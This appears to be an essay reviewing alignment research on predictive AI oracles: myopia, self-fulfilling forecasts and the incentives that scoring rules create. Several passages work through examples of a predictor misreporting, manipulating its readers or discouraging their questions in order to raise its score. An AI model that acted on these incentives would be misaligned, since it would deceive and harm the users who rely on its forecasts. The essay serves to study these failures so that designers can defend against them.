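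An engineer replies that "optimising" accuracy doesn't mean the machine is trying to accomplish anything. An algorithm adjusts it after each error, and it makes fewer errors over time. The intern still wants to know whether the strategy this process produces would manipulate users if that improved its accuracy. An economist compares the strategies inside a learning system to politicians facing an election, where one who sacrifices results now for better results later loses to a rival who doesn't. If training works like that, which is disputed, it should eliminate long-range manipulation. But the argument doesn't cover a forecast that comes true because people read it, since that forecast improves accuracy on the same question it answers. A mathematician adds that a learning process need not settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and might cycle or drift indefinitely.

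The story also raises a problem with rewarding better predictions. A prediction market pays traders who have information that its prices don't yet reflect, and traders can get that advantage by causing the event themselves, in the extreme case by betting on a death and then arranging it.

In 2020, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere collected some milder cases involving human forecasters. Traders on PredictIt, a political betting site, made up polls to fool other forecasters and the media. A fatalistic forecast of the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone may have helped bring the disease under control early. If so, people made the forecast wrong by taking it seriously. Sempere admits that some of the examples are speculative. The PredictIt traders are closer to the intern's worry, because they interfered on purpose to do better in a forecasting contest.

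### Optimising in one direction

Abram Demski had set out the idea behind the story less than three weeks earlier. *Partial Agency* (2019) starts from the observation that when our beliefs and the world don't match, we think we should change the beliefs. A formula for accuracy only measures the gap between the two, and a system could close that gap by changing either. Demski uses the term *partial agency* for optimising something through some channels of influence while leaving others alone. One example is a system that improves its accuracy only by changing its beliefs. Another is an AI system that pursues a goal but doesn't interfere with its own off button.

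Three names were in circulation for this. Hubinger had been calling it "myopia", Demski preferred "directionality", and a third researcher used "stop-gradients", after a deep-learning technique that prevents training from adjusting a network through one part of a calculation. Demski explains the last name with the standard formula for an equilibrium in game theory:

a* = the *a* that maximises f(a, a*)

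A player's payoff depends on its strategy both directly and through what the other players expect that strategy to be. In equilibrium, each player chooses its best strategy while treating those expectations as fixed, even though the expected strategy and the chosen one are the same. Similarly, a predictor that optimises in one direction would choose the report that best fits the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed, even if the report affects it.

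One commenter thought this was the wrong distinction, arguing that people want to minimise the gap between beliefs and reality only as a means to other ends, and stop pursuing accuracy when it no longer serves those ends. Demski agreed that accuracy is usually a means, but replied that in machine learning it is the final aim of the training procedure, so designers need to know whether that procedure also rewards changing the data. This seems right to me for oracles in particular, where a scoring rule is the whole reward.

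Wei Dai pointed out that a predictor that ignores later questions could still tamper with the grader, so the three names don't quite describe the same thing. Demski accepted this and concluded that optimising in one direction implies myopia, but not the reverse.

Demski's *Defining Myopia*, published four days after the parable, defines the weaker property precisely. Suppose a system makes a series of decisions and receives a reward after each. Let fₙ(i) be the weight of the *i*th reward in the *n*th decision. For a predictor that maximises its total score, every weight is 1. Under what Demski calls *absolute myopia*, fₙ(n) is 1 and all the other weights are zero, so the predictor chooses each answer only for the reward that follows it. If each question is one decision, this is episodic myopia.

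Absolute myopia rules out giving a worse answer now to get better scores later, but as Demski notes, it doesn't rule out choosing strategically among self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the bank run.

The definition also requires a predictor to pass up misreports that would lower its total loss. Suppose that each misreport adds 0.04 to the loss on its own question and takes 0.2 off the loss on the next one. If the predictor misreports every time, its loss on every question after the first is 0.16 lower. An absolutely myopic predictor never misreports, because it makes each decision only for the score on the current question, which a misreport worsens. Demski warns that this breaks down if the predictor can bargain with itself across decisions, as players do when they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The two counterfactual oracles that hid helpful designs in their answers cooperated in this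 way, and a single oracle might do the same with its later self.

Hubinger wanted something stronger than absolute myopia. In a comment, he distinguished goals about the world, goals about the system's own experience, and goals about its output, and argued that only the last would be safe. Demski objected that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by rating each output by its expected consequences. Hubinger then added that the rating must depend on the output directly, not through its consequences. This is close to what consequence-blindness requires, though neither offered a way to train a system to meet the condition.

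By then, the proviso had become a requirement called myopia. LessWrong's reference page *Myopia* now describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query and doesn't try to influence future outcomes. This wording is ambiguous in the same way as Ban's.

### Why erasure can't replace myopia

The escape argument showed that erasure doesn't restrain an oracle that looks beyond the present question. Even without escaping, such an oracle can improve its later scores by steering its readers towards easier questions.

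In a hypothetical example, a user asks a counterfactual oracle whether a pilot project will meet its target. The oracle believes the probability is 0.5. If it reports 0.5, the user will try something unfamiliar and ask ten questions that are almost coin tosses. If it reports 0.7, the user will expand the project and ask ten routine questions instead. The expected Brier loss on each routine question is 0.2 lower than on each near coin toss, roughly the difference between being 50% sure of an answer and being 95% sure. Each answer has an independent 1% chance of an erasure, which hides and scores it.

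Misreporting adds 0.2², or 0.04, to today's loss, but only if today's answer is scored:

0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004

The benefit arises only if the user reads today's answer, and then only on those later questions that are scored:

0.99 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0198

For an oracle that adds up its losses, the lie therefore pays about fifty times over.

Rare scoring makes the benefit of dishonesty small, but it reduces the loss by the same factor. If ε is the probability of erasure, the loss is 0.04ε and the benefit is 2ε(1 − ε), so the benefit is 50(1 − ε) times the loss. Without erasure, if every answer were both read and scored, the ratio would be 50. With erasure at 1%, it is 49.5. The designer would have to hide more than 98% of answers before honesty became the better policy in this example, and the oracle would then be of little use.

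The effect on later questions doesn't need to be large, either. A report that is off by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the loss if scored. At an ε of 0.01, the oracle benefits from such a report if it lowers the expected loss on all later questions together by slightly more than 0.0025. An oracle with thousands of users and years of questions ahead might find many opportunities of this size if it can predict how users will react. Current forecasting systems may be poor at predicting such reactions, but Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their oracle to be safe at any level of intelligence.

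An episodically myopic oracle gives the second calculation no weight. It compares a cost of 0.0004 with a benefit of zero and reports 0.5.

### Many easy questions, or none

In the example, the user asks ten later questions whatever the oracle reports. If the report can also change how many questions people ask, the way the designer defines the score matters. A reader of John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) remarked that "minimise prediction error" could mean minimising error over the whole set of predictions instead of on each one. Another participant in the discussion thought this was relatively easy to avoid in a well-constructed system. That may be true, but getting it wrong would have odd consequences.

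Ten easy questions with an expected Brier loss of 0.05 each add an expected 0.5 to the oracle's total error. If the designer instead records accuracy, as 1 minus the loss, the same questions add an expected 9.5 to the oracle's total accuracy. The two scales are equivalent on any single question, but they create opposite incentives when the predictor can influence how many questions it is asked. A predictor that maximises total accuracy gains from every additional question, especially easy ones, so it has an incentive to keep people coming back to ask about trivia, whereas one that minimises total error has an incentive to make people stop asking.

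It could do this by giving useless answers. Suppose a counterfactual oracle believes 0.5 and reports 1, which adds 0.25 to its expected loss if the answer is scored. A user who reads the answer loses confidence in the oracle and never asks the next hundred questions, each of which would have had an expected loss of 0.1 if scored. With erasure at 1%, the absurd answer adds 0.0025 to the expected loss on the current question and removes 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.099, from the expected loss on later ones. The logarithmic score creates the same tendency, because it is never above zero and so further questions can't raise the total.

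No constant balances the two incentives for every question, because questions differ in difficulty. If the score for each question is *c* minus the loss, the predictor gains from questions with an expected loss below *c* and loses from those above it. Setting *c* at 0.25 makes coin tosses neutral but still rewards the predictor for attracting easy questions. Averaging the losses instead of adding them up doesn't help much, since the predictor then gains from any question easier than its average so far. These incentives disappear only if the predictor gives later questions no weight.

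### A predictor that doesn't recognise itself

All these schemes need a predictor that treats its reports as actions that affect the world. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a machine-learning system would treat them that way. A system trained on data about itself looks for patterns in that data as it would in any other. Its model of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts are usually right, but it would have no special reason to identify that machine with itself. Maxwell called such a system a dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from the physical world, and offered $100 for a clear account of how it could still go wrong.

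If a dualist predictor needed to know what Predict-O-Matic would forecast next, it might simulate Predict-O-Matic, which would simulate itself, and so on without end. Maxwell expected this to waste computing power or make the system fall back on a cruder model, neither of which seemed dangerous.

Maxwell also argued that a predictor can't include its forecast in the evidence while it is still working the forecast out. This was a reply to the parable's engineer, who reasons that once a forecast counts as part of the evidence, its probability becomes that of "an event given that event", which is one. Maxwell compared the predictor with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that publishing this opinion would bring the price down, and searches for a column that would remain true after publication. That search is a separate step, and Maxwell saw no reason for a predictor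 to perform it unless somebody built it in. If Maxwell is right, the predictor couldn't plan to make later questions easier either, since it wouldn't know that the answers were its own.

Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the predictor that it has to model itself, it holds two descriptions of the same process, one that it uses to make predictions and one in its picture of the world. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and that is the "ego" that Maxwell thought would need special code. Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically understand its own code, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains. They didn't reach agreement. Hubinger's argument shows why a predictor might reuse its own machinery to forecast what a similar machine will do, but I don't think it shows that the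 predictor would treat that machine's forecasts as its own choices.

Demski replied that self-fulfilling forecasts don't depend on this. Someone might often ask the predictor what they are going to do, and tend to do it. The first forecasts make this person's behavior slightly more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behavior more regular still. The person and the predictor arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast together without anyone searching for one. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it may forecast the final pattern right away.

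Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave a small mathematical model of the same effect. In each round, a predictor names one of two outcomes, A or B, at random, using its current probability estimates. If it names A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it names B, then B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts and only estimates how often each outcome occurs. When it names B in a fraction *f* of rounds, B happens in a fraction *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*), which is slightly more than *f*. Its estimate for B therefore rises slowly, and in the limit it always names B.

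With these numbers, the drift is far too slow to matter. A predictor that averages over its whole history would need about 10³⁰ times as many rounds to halve the remaining share of A. But if naming A produced A only 60% of the time, each halving would take less than six times as many rounds. So even a predictor with no self-knowledge can drift towards the forecast that best fulfils itself. The speed depends on how much more reliably that forecast fulfils itself than the alternatives do.

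Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose predictor has a crude theory about "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself. The theory is that the box makes self-fulfilling forecasts chosen to maximise the number of paperclips. A user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the user protects them, which depends on what the box reports. According to the theory, the box will report the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because worried users buy more paper and therefore more paperclips. The predictor reports that probability as the correct one, which makes the theory true.

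### Belief in other superpredictors

In a follow-up, Maxwell accepted that a predictor without self-awareness could still make self-fulfilling forecasts. It only has to believe that some machine exists whose forecasts always come true. Suppose the predictor builds its picture of the future like a story, revising any part that looks implausible. In the story, an important person consults the infallible machine and acts on its forecast. If the forecast turns out wrong, the story is implausible, so the predictor revises the forecast. The person then acts differently, and the predictor has to revise the events as well. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast matches the events that follow from it. Maxwell later conceded that this might not happen, because correcting one part of the story might spoil another, but still expected a good search method to end up at a fixed point, since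 fixed points are among the most plausible stories available.

Repeated use can have the same result. In the bank example, a published forecast of 30% makes the chance of a run about 25%. If the newspaper asks again and the predictor takes its last forecast into account, it will report about 25%, and further rounds will lower the forecast towards the fixed point at 10%. Two predictors that have no model of themselves can also move towards the fixed point if each has access to the other's forecasts.

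Maxwell suggested asking for forecasts that assume people will take no action and will ignore both the answer and every other superpredictor, present or future. This poses the counterfactual oracle's question in words instead of through random erasure. No answers have to be hidden, and the assumption can cover machines that the designer doesn't control. But the predictor has to work out what such a world would be like, whereas erasure gives it real cases of unread forecasts to learn from.

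## When the forecast changes the event it is scored on

Even an episodically myopic predictor, which has no reason to make tomorrow's questions easier, can gain by making today's question easier if people read its answer before the event happens. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run was an example. Classical theory excludes such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy made this exclusion explicit in 1956 by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

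Writers on oracles knew that this assumption could fail, but they mostly assumed that a predictor rewarded for accuracy would then look for a fixed point. They worried about which one it would find, as the intern does in Demski's story. Oesterheld and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on whether an oracle would have any incentive to report a fixed point, proved that in general it would not. Even if a predictor faces a single question, knows exactly how its readers will react and has one honest answer available, it may score better by reporting something else.

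A report is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score when its own effect on the outcome is counted. Perdomo and colleagues introduced both this term and "performative prediction" in a 2020 machine-learning paper.

### One question with one honest answer

Suppose a website asks an AI system for the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and publishes the answer. People like to back projects that they expect to succeed, so a higher forecast brings in more money. If the site publishes *p*, the true probability becomes

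f(p) = p* + a(p − p*)

Here p* is the fixed point, and *a* is the number of percentage points the true probability rises when the forecast rises by one point. If p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.4, readers' reactions to a change in the forecast move the true probability by less than the forecast changed, because *a* is below 1. The only forecast that matches the true probability it produces is then 0.7.

The proof for the Brier score split the expected loss into the squared gap between report and probability, and a remainder that did not depend on the report. Here the remainder is f(1 − f), which does depend on the report. The table shows both parts and the expected quadratic score, which is 1 minus twice their sum.

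| Report | True probability once published | Squared gap | Remainder | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.014 | 0.236 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.580 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.628 |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.640 |

The honest report scores 0.58. Reporting certainty scores 0.64, even though the system estimates that the campaign would then succeed only 82% of the time.

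When *a* is below one half, the best report under the quadratic score is

p* + a(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2a)),

cut off at 0 or 1 if the formula runs past the end of the scale, as it does for this campaign. A weaker influence has a milder effect. With p* = 0.6 and a = 0.2, the best report is about 0.633 and the true probability is then about 0.607. When *a* is above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1.

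The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, so claiming certainty is never worthwhile while any doubt remains. But the best report can still differ from the true probability. For the campaign with p* = 0.7 and a = 0.4, the best report is about 0.85, which makes the true probability about 0.76.

The 2017 company simulation doesn't have this problem. The forecast shifted the company's average profit but didn't change the size of the random noise around it, so no report could make the profit more predictable. But moving the probability of a yes-or-no event towards 0 or 1 makes the event more predictable.

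### A stake in the outcome

The same result follows from the curve G that underlies every proper rule. For a report of *p*, the score if the event happens exceeds the score if it doesn't by G′(p), the slope of the curve at *p*. So a forecaster that has reported *p* in effect holds a bet worth G′(p) on the event. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a report of 0.7 is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which is equivalent to a bet of 0.4 on the event.

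This is harmless when nobody can affect the event. If the report can affect it, there are two pressures on the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues separate them by calculating how fast the expected score changes as the report rises:

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × G′(p)

The first term pulls the report towards the true probability, with a strength that depends on G″(p), the curvature of the graph. The second term pushes the report towards values that make the outcome more favourable to the bet, and it equals the report's influence on the outcome times the size of the bet.

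At an honest report the first term is zero, because f(p) equals *p*. The second usually isn't, so a small lie pays, as it does for a forecaster with an outside interest in the report. Raising the campaign forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers the expected Brier loss by about 0.0016. The best report lies where the pressures balance, unless the scale ends first:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The direction of the lie depends on how people react. The Brier score favours reports that are too extreme if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and reports that are too cautious if it makes the event less likely. Suppose the campaign's supporters relax when they expect success, so that *a* is −0.4. The best report then falls to about 0.66, which brings in a few more donations and raises the true chance of success to about 0.72.

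All of this assumes that the predictor knows *f*, where f(p) is the predictor's own belief about the event given that it reports *p*. The user doesn't know *f*. A predictor with no idea how its readers react would have nothing to exploit, while one with mistaken ideas about them would distort its reports in line with those mistakes.

### How common the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their first proposition that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in general. For any such rule and any fixed point at which no outcome has probability 0 or 1, there is a world with dampened influence where that fixed point is the only one, yet some other report scores higher.

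The proof starts from the extreme case f(p) = p, where the true probability always equals the forecast. Every report is then honest and has expected score G(p). Since G is strictly convex, some report p′ scores higher than p*. If the true probability is then shifted very slightly towards p*, all the other fixed points disappear, but the expected score of p′ hardly changes, so p′ still scores higher than p*.

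If p* = 0.5 and a = 0.8, an honest forecaster reports 0.5 and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Reporting 1 instead raises the event's true probability to 0.9 and cuts the expected loss to 0.10.

Their second theorem applies when *f* is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, and its value and slope at any given point vary continuously, so that they have no positive chance of hitting one exact pair of numbers. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and performatively optimal. This is because, under the formula for the two pressures, an honest report can be optimal only if f′(p)G′(p) is zero, which means that either the report has no influence at that point or the bet is zero there. For the Brier score, the bet is zero only at 0.5. A randomly drawn function would meet either condition at its fixed point only by coincidence.

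"Almost never" is relative to that way of drawing *f*, which assigns zero probability to forecasts having no effect on the outcome, as in weather forecasting. The theorem also excludes reports of exactly 0 or 1. If announcing that a bank will certainly fail makes its failure certain, the announcement is both honest and optimal. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gap is, and it holds even for a forecast that is off by a millionth.

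### How far off the best report can be

For a yes-or-no question, the balance between the pressures gives an upper bound on the gap:

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

This is the two-outcome form of Oesterheld and colleagues' third theorem. In words, the error is at most the report's influence times the bet, divided by the curvature. The full theorem covers any number of outcomes, with the length of a vector as the bet and the smallest curvature in any direction as the curvature.

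Under the Brier score, the bound on the error is *L* times the report's distance from one half, where *L* is the most that the true probability can move for each unit of change in the report. The error is therefore never more than *L*/2. With *L* = 0.4, a forecast of 0.55 is off by at most 0.02, and a forecast of 1 by at most 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22*L* for any report, less than half the worst case for Brier. By this measure, the logarithmic score seems better for asking an influential oracle a yes-or-no question.

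The distance between the best report and the fixed point can be larger than the error, because moving the report away from the fixed point also moves the true probability in the same direction. If L is below 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. The bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and a better proof would not fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there are dampened worlds where the only fixed point is almost at one end of the scale and the best report is almost at the other.

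They sketch a less extreme world whose only fixed point is 0.8. For a forecast p below 0.8, the true probability is 0.024 + 0.97p, which is always within 0.024 of the forecast. For forecasts of 0.8 and above, the true probability is 0.8. Under the Brier score, the honest report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16. The predictor does best by reporting 0, which makes the event's probability 0.024 and the expected loss also 0.024.

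This case is more worrying than the crowdfunding campaign. The published forecast is off by just 2.4 percentage points, so anyone checking the system's record would find it excellent. Yet the forecast has lowered the event's probability from 80% to almost nothing. Checking that a question has a single, good fixed point doesn't protect the user from a predictor that maximises its score.

### Rules built for influential forecasters

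The bound depends on the scoring rule only through the ratio of bet to curvature, so a designer can try to choose a curve that keeps this ratio small everywhere. This works for two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, whose slope is e^(Kp) and whose curvature is Ke^(Kp). The ratio is therefore 1/K at every point, and the error is at most L/K. Setting K to L/ε keeps the error within a tolerance ε.

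For the crowdfunding campaign, with L = 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.01, K is 40. The best report is then about 0.717, which makes the true probability about 0.707. Under the quadratic score, the best report is 1 and the true probability is 0.82.

The drawback of an exponential rule is that it makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a lie of a given size grows with e^(Kp). A designer would need K = 50 for L = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, and the penalty is then about 72 billion times as large for a belief of 0.75 as for a belief of 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A network trained on such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

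Their sixth theorem shows that any rule with a tight enough guarantee has the same defect. For a lie of fixed size, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties across beliefs in the middle of the scale grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. For L = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.001 and beliefs between one quarter and three quarters, their formula gives a ratio of at least 650 million. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bound falls below 1, which any rule satisfies. The theorem therefore shows that very precise guarantees are impractical, but leaves open whether a rule with less variation in its penalties could keep errors to around one percentage point.

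With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the worst-case error below a positive bound that depends on the amount of influence L. For small L, this bound grows at least in proportion to L.

Suppose the possible outcomes for a bank are a run, a takeover and business as usual. For some report, the scoring rule may give the forecaster a higher score if there is a run, and equal scores for the other two outcomes. The forecaster can then move probability from "business as usual" to "takeover" with little loss in score. If rumours of a takeover make depositors nervous, this change makes a run more likely and so raises the forecaster's expected score.

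To prevent this, the rule has to penalize small shifts between the other two outcomes heavily compared with the size of the bet, but geometry limits how heavy that penalty can be. All possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G is like a bowl above it, with contour lines joining points of equal height. The protection against sideways lies at any point equals how sharply the contour line bends there. A small loop can bend sharply all the way round, but a contour that surrounds a large part of the triangle must bend gently in places. The misleading report in the proof is at one of these places. With only two outcomes, the forecasts form a line, so there is no sideways direction to exploit.

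The error proved unavoidable is small, about 0.013L when L is small. The quadratic score gives the best known guarantee for three outcomes, an error of at most about 0.82L. Both figures use the straight-line distance between forecasts, in which moving ten percentage points from one outcome to another counts as 0.14. The error of the best possible rule lies between these two figures, and the gap is wide enough that the practical effect of having a third outcome remains unclear.

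### Simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated best reports numerically. For yes-or-no questions, they used the straight-line function from the campaign example, varying its slope (the strength of the forecast's influence) from 0 to 1 and trying every position of the fixed point. Under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score, the worst error matched the theoretical bound for slopes up to 0.5, so the bound can't be improved in that range without knowing more about the world. Above 0.5, the worst error shrinks again, because the true probability follows the forecast more closely and the report can't go below 0 or above 1.

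The second set of simulations used five outcomes and the quadratic score. Each world was a random matrix that turned the published forecast into a true distribution. The researchers generated 1,000 worlds and kept the 948 for which their program found the best report within two minutes. The mean inaccuracy, the distance between the best report and the true distribution, was 0.100, and the mean distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152. Shifting about 7 and 11 percentage points of probability, respectively, from one outcome to another would produce these distances.

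Inaccuracy varied widely between worlds, falling below 0.042 in a quarter of them and above 0.138 in another quarter. The strength of influence explained only part of this variation, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.41, for the fixed point's distance from a forecast giving all five outcomes equal chances. That fits the account of the two pressures, since under the quadratic score the forecaster's bet is larger when the forecast is more lopsided. The theoretical bound based on influence alone was very loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A bound that also used the published report was much closer, but a user can calculate it only after receiving the report.

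Such worlds can show that the theorems don't depend on freak examples, because the incentive to misreport was often large enough to matter even in matrices that nobody selected for the purpose. But they can't show how inaccurate a real oracle would be. The fitted lines in the paper imply an average influence of about 0.56, which means that a change in the forecast could shift the truth by more than half the size of that change in the most sensitive direction. Forecasts of elections or share prices may sometimes have that much effect, but most published forecasts surely have far less. If L is 0.02, the error on a yes-or-no question under the Brier score is at most one percentage point. Real reactions to forecasts are also unlikely to follow a straight line.

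### Auditing the forecaster

A year earlier, Chan (2022) studied a smaller model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and added a threat of punishment. After the forecast, an auditor may discover that the expert misreported, and the expert then pays a fine. For example, a court can demand a bank's documents if the bank misstates an economic figure.

The model starts from *p*, the probability the event would have if the forecast had no influence, and any other report counts as manipulation. In one version, *drift*, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early and push up prices. Drift uses the same straight-line function as before. In the other version, *reversion*, an extreme forecast moves the true probability towards one half, as when voters hear that their candidate is almost certain to win and some stay at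 home, which makes the race closer.

Under reversion, even the report that Chan counts as honest is wrong once published. If *p* is 0.7 and the expert reports 0.7, the true probability becomes 0.668. Chan's standard of honesty is therefore the counterfactual oracle's answer. Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask for a forecast that is right once published, though the two standards agree under drift.

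In both versions, the chance that an auditor catches the expert is zero for an honest report and rises with the size of the lie. Chan proves that no fine, however large, makes honest reporting optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless *p* is 0, 0.5 or 1. Like the score itself, the audit fails to deter tiny lies, because they carry almost no risk of detection and their benefit outweighs that risk.

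Fines reduce the size of the lie. Suppose the chance of detection is the square of the lie, so that an expert who is off by 0.1 has a 1% chance of being caught. For the crowdfunding campaign, the best report under Chan's version of the quadratic score is 1 without an audit. A fine of 1, which equals the largest possible Brier loss, lowers it to about 0.767, and a fine of 10 lowers it to about 0.708. Chan also compared the quadratic score numerically with the logarithmic score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. Under drift, none of the three came closest to honesty in every case, and under reversion the logarithmic score was the furthest from it. A designer who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't be sure which rule to choose.

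Chan's remedy is to pay the expert the same amount whatever happens, instead of scoring the forecast against the outcome, and to keep the audit. The expert then has no stake in the event, so only the expected fine depends on the report, and it is lowest when the report is honest. Without the audit, this constant payment is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one.

In effect, the audit replaces the scoring rule. Its expected fine is proportional to the squared distance between the report and *p*, which doesn't depend on the report. The Brier score penalises a misreport in the same way when nobody can influence the event. Erasure achieves the same thing by collecting outcomes that no forecast has influenced. The audit needs no hidden answers, but it needs an auditor who can determine how far a report is from a probability that nobody observes.

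Chan acknowledges this problem, noting that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. It is also unclear how to fine an algorithm. The model assumes that the expert already knows *p*, so it does not show whether a fixed salary would motivate anyone to find out. The kind of audit Chan imagines seems more realistic for people, who leave documents behind, than for a system whose forecasts are better than any auditor's.

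### Honest forecasts that do harm

Even if a designer could make a predictor report only fixed points, the results might be bad. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be honest, but the 90% forecast would be a disaster for the bank.

The table gives the expected Brier loss for the three fixed points and for two other reports, using the function from Oesterheld and colleagues' paper.

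| Published chance of a run | True chance once published | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, so the score doesn't favor the safe bank over the doomed one. The report with the lowest expected loss is a false one, that a run is certain. The best reassuring report, about 3%, has a higher expected loss. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is also alarming, at about 97%, and the true chance of a run is then about 94%. Neither score accounts for depositors' interests, and alarming forecasts do better only because depositors' reactions to them can push the chance of a run closer to 1 than reactions to reassuring forecasts can push it to 0.

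Strictly proper rules necessarily rank fixed points, because an honest report of p has expected score G(p) and G is strictly convex. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is always the one with the lowest or highest probability. With more outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of others always scores worse than at least one of them. A symmetric rule such as Brier's therefore favors fixed points whose outcomes are easier to predict.

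An asymmetric rule can favour one particular outcome. The exponential rule that keeps reports nearly honest does this because its slope is positive everywhere, so the forecaster always scores higher if the event happens. In the bank example, it ranks the 90% fixed point first. A designer could reverse the curve so that the 10% fixed point ranked first, but would need to know beforehand which answer was dangerous. That is possible for bank runs but much harder for an oracle that answers all kinds of questions.

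Armstrong argued that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, so a charity that predicts accurately gets nothing. If the donor adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The accurate prediction depends on how the donor responds to the prediction, not on the original cheque or the size of the adjustment, which could be a penny.

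There may also be no accurate prediction. If the generous donor gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, every prediction is wrong. A fixed point is certain to exist only if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps like the one at the donor's cutoff.

Armstrong conceded that real donors rarely behave like this, and that a self-confirming forecast will usually be close to what would have happened anyway. He saw more danger in forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI system for next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may conclude that the business has no future and close it. If it answers £10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either forecast could come true without telling the owner much about the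 company as it was. Armstrong also imagined a profit forecast whose digits, read as letters of the alphabet, hinted that the owner should build a superintelligence, which would then deliver exactly that profit.

A simple predictor that has only given ordinary forecasts is unlikely to produce such an answer. Armstrong worried that it might get there gradually, since small effects on its readers would teach it which forecasts tend to confirm themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor that reaches a fixed point without optimising which one it reaches is probably safer than one that maximises its score. They describe learning procedures that behave this way, whose results depend on where learning starts.

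## Whether training produces a myopic predictor

A predictor that maximises its score gives the performatively optimal report, but a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a predictor. Training uses the score to adjust a network's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the trained network follows some *policy*, a way of turning questions into reports. That policy may miss chances to raise the score, or it may optimise for something the designer never scored. Myopia is a property of the policy, and two training procedures can produce different policies from the same score.

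### Retraining on the latest outcomes

When predictions change the data, practitioners usually retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then fits a new model to data that its own lending has affected, uses that model, collects more data and fits again. The paper calls this *repeated risk minimisation*. Each round finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the outcomes the previous model led to, and treats those outcomes as given.

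If the process settles, it settles on a model that is the best one for the outcomes it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable*. For a forecaster with a strictly proper score, this condition is easy to work out. Once the forecaster has published p*, the true probability is f(p*). Holding that probability fixed, the report with the best expected score is f(p*) itself, so p* can be the best report only if p* = f(p*). Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, conclude that the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. (They are the Rubi and Johannes of the earlier sections.)

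One round of retraining therefore replaces the report *p* with f(p). For the crowdfunding campaign with a fixed point at 0.7 and an influence of 0.4, a first report of 0.5 makes the true probability 0.62, which becomes the next report. The reports after that are 0.668, 0.687 and 0.695. Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.7.

Convergence requires the influence to be moderate. The general theorem in *Performative Prediction* covers models with many parameters and guarantees a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the true probability must move less than the report does.

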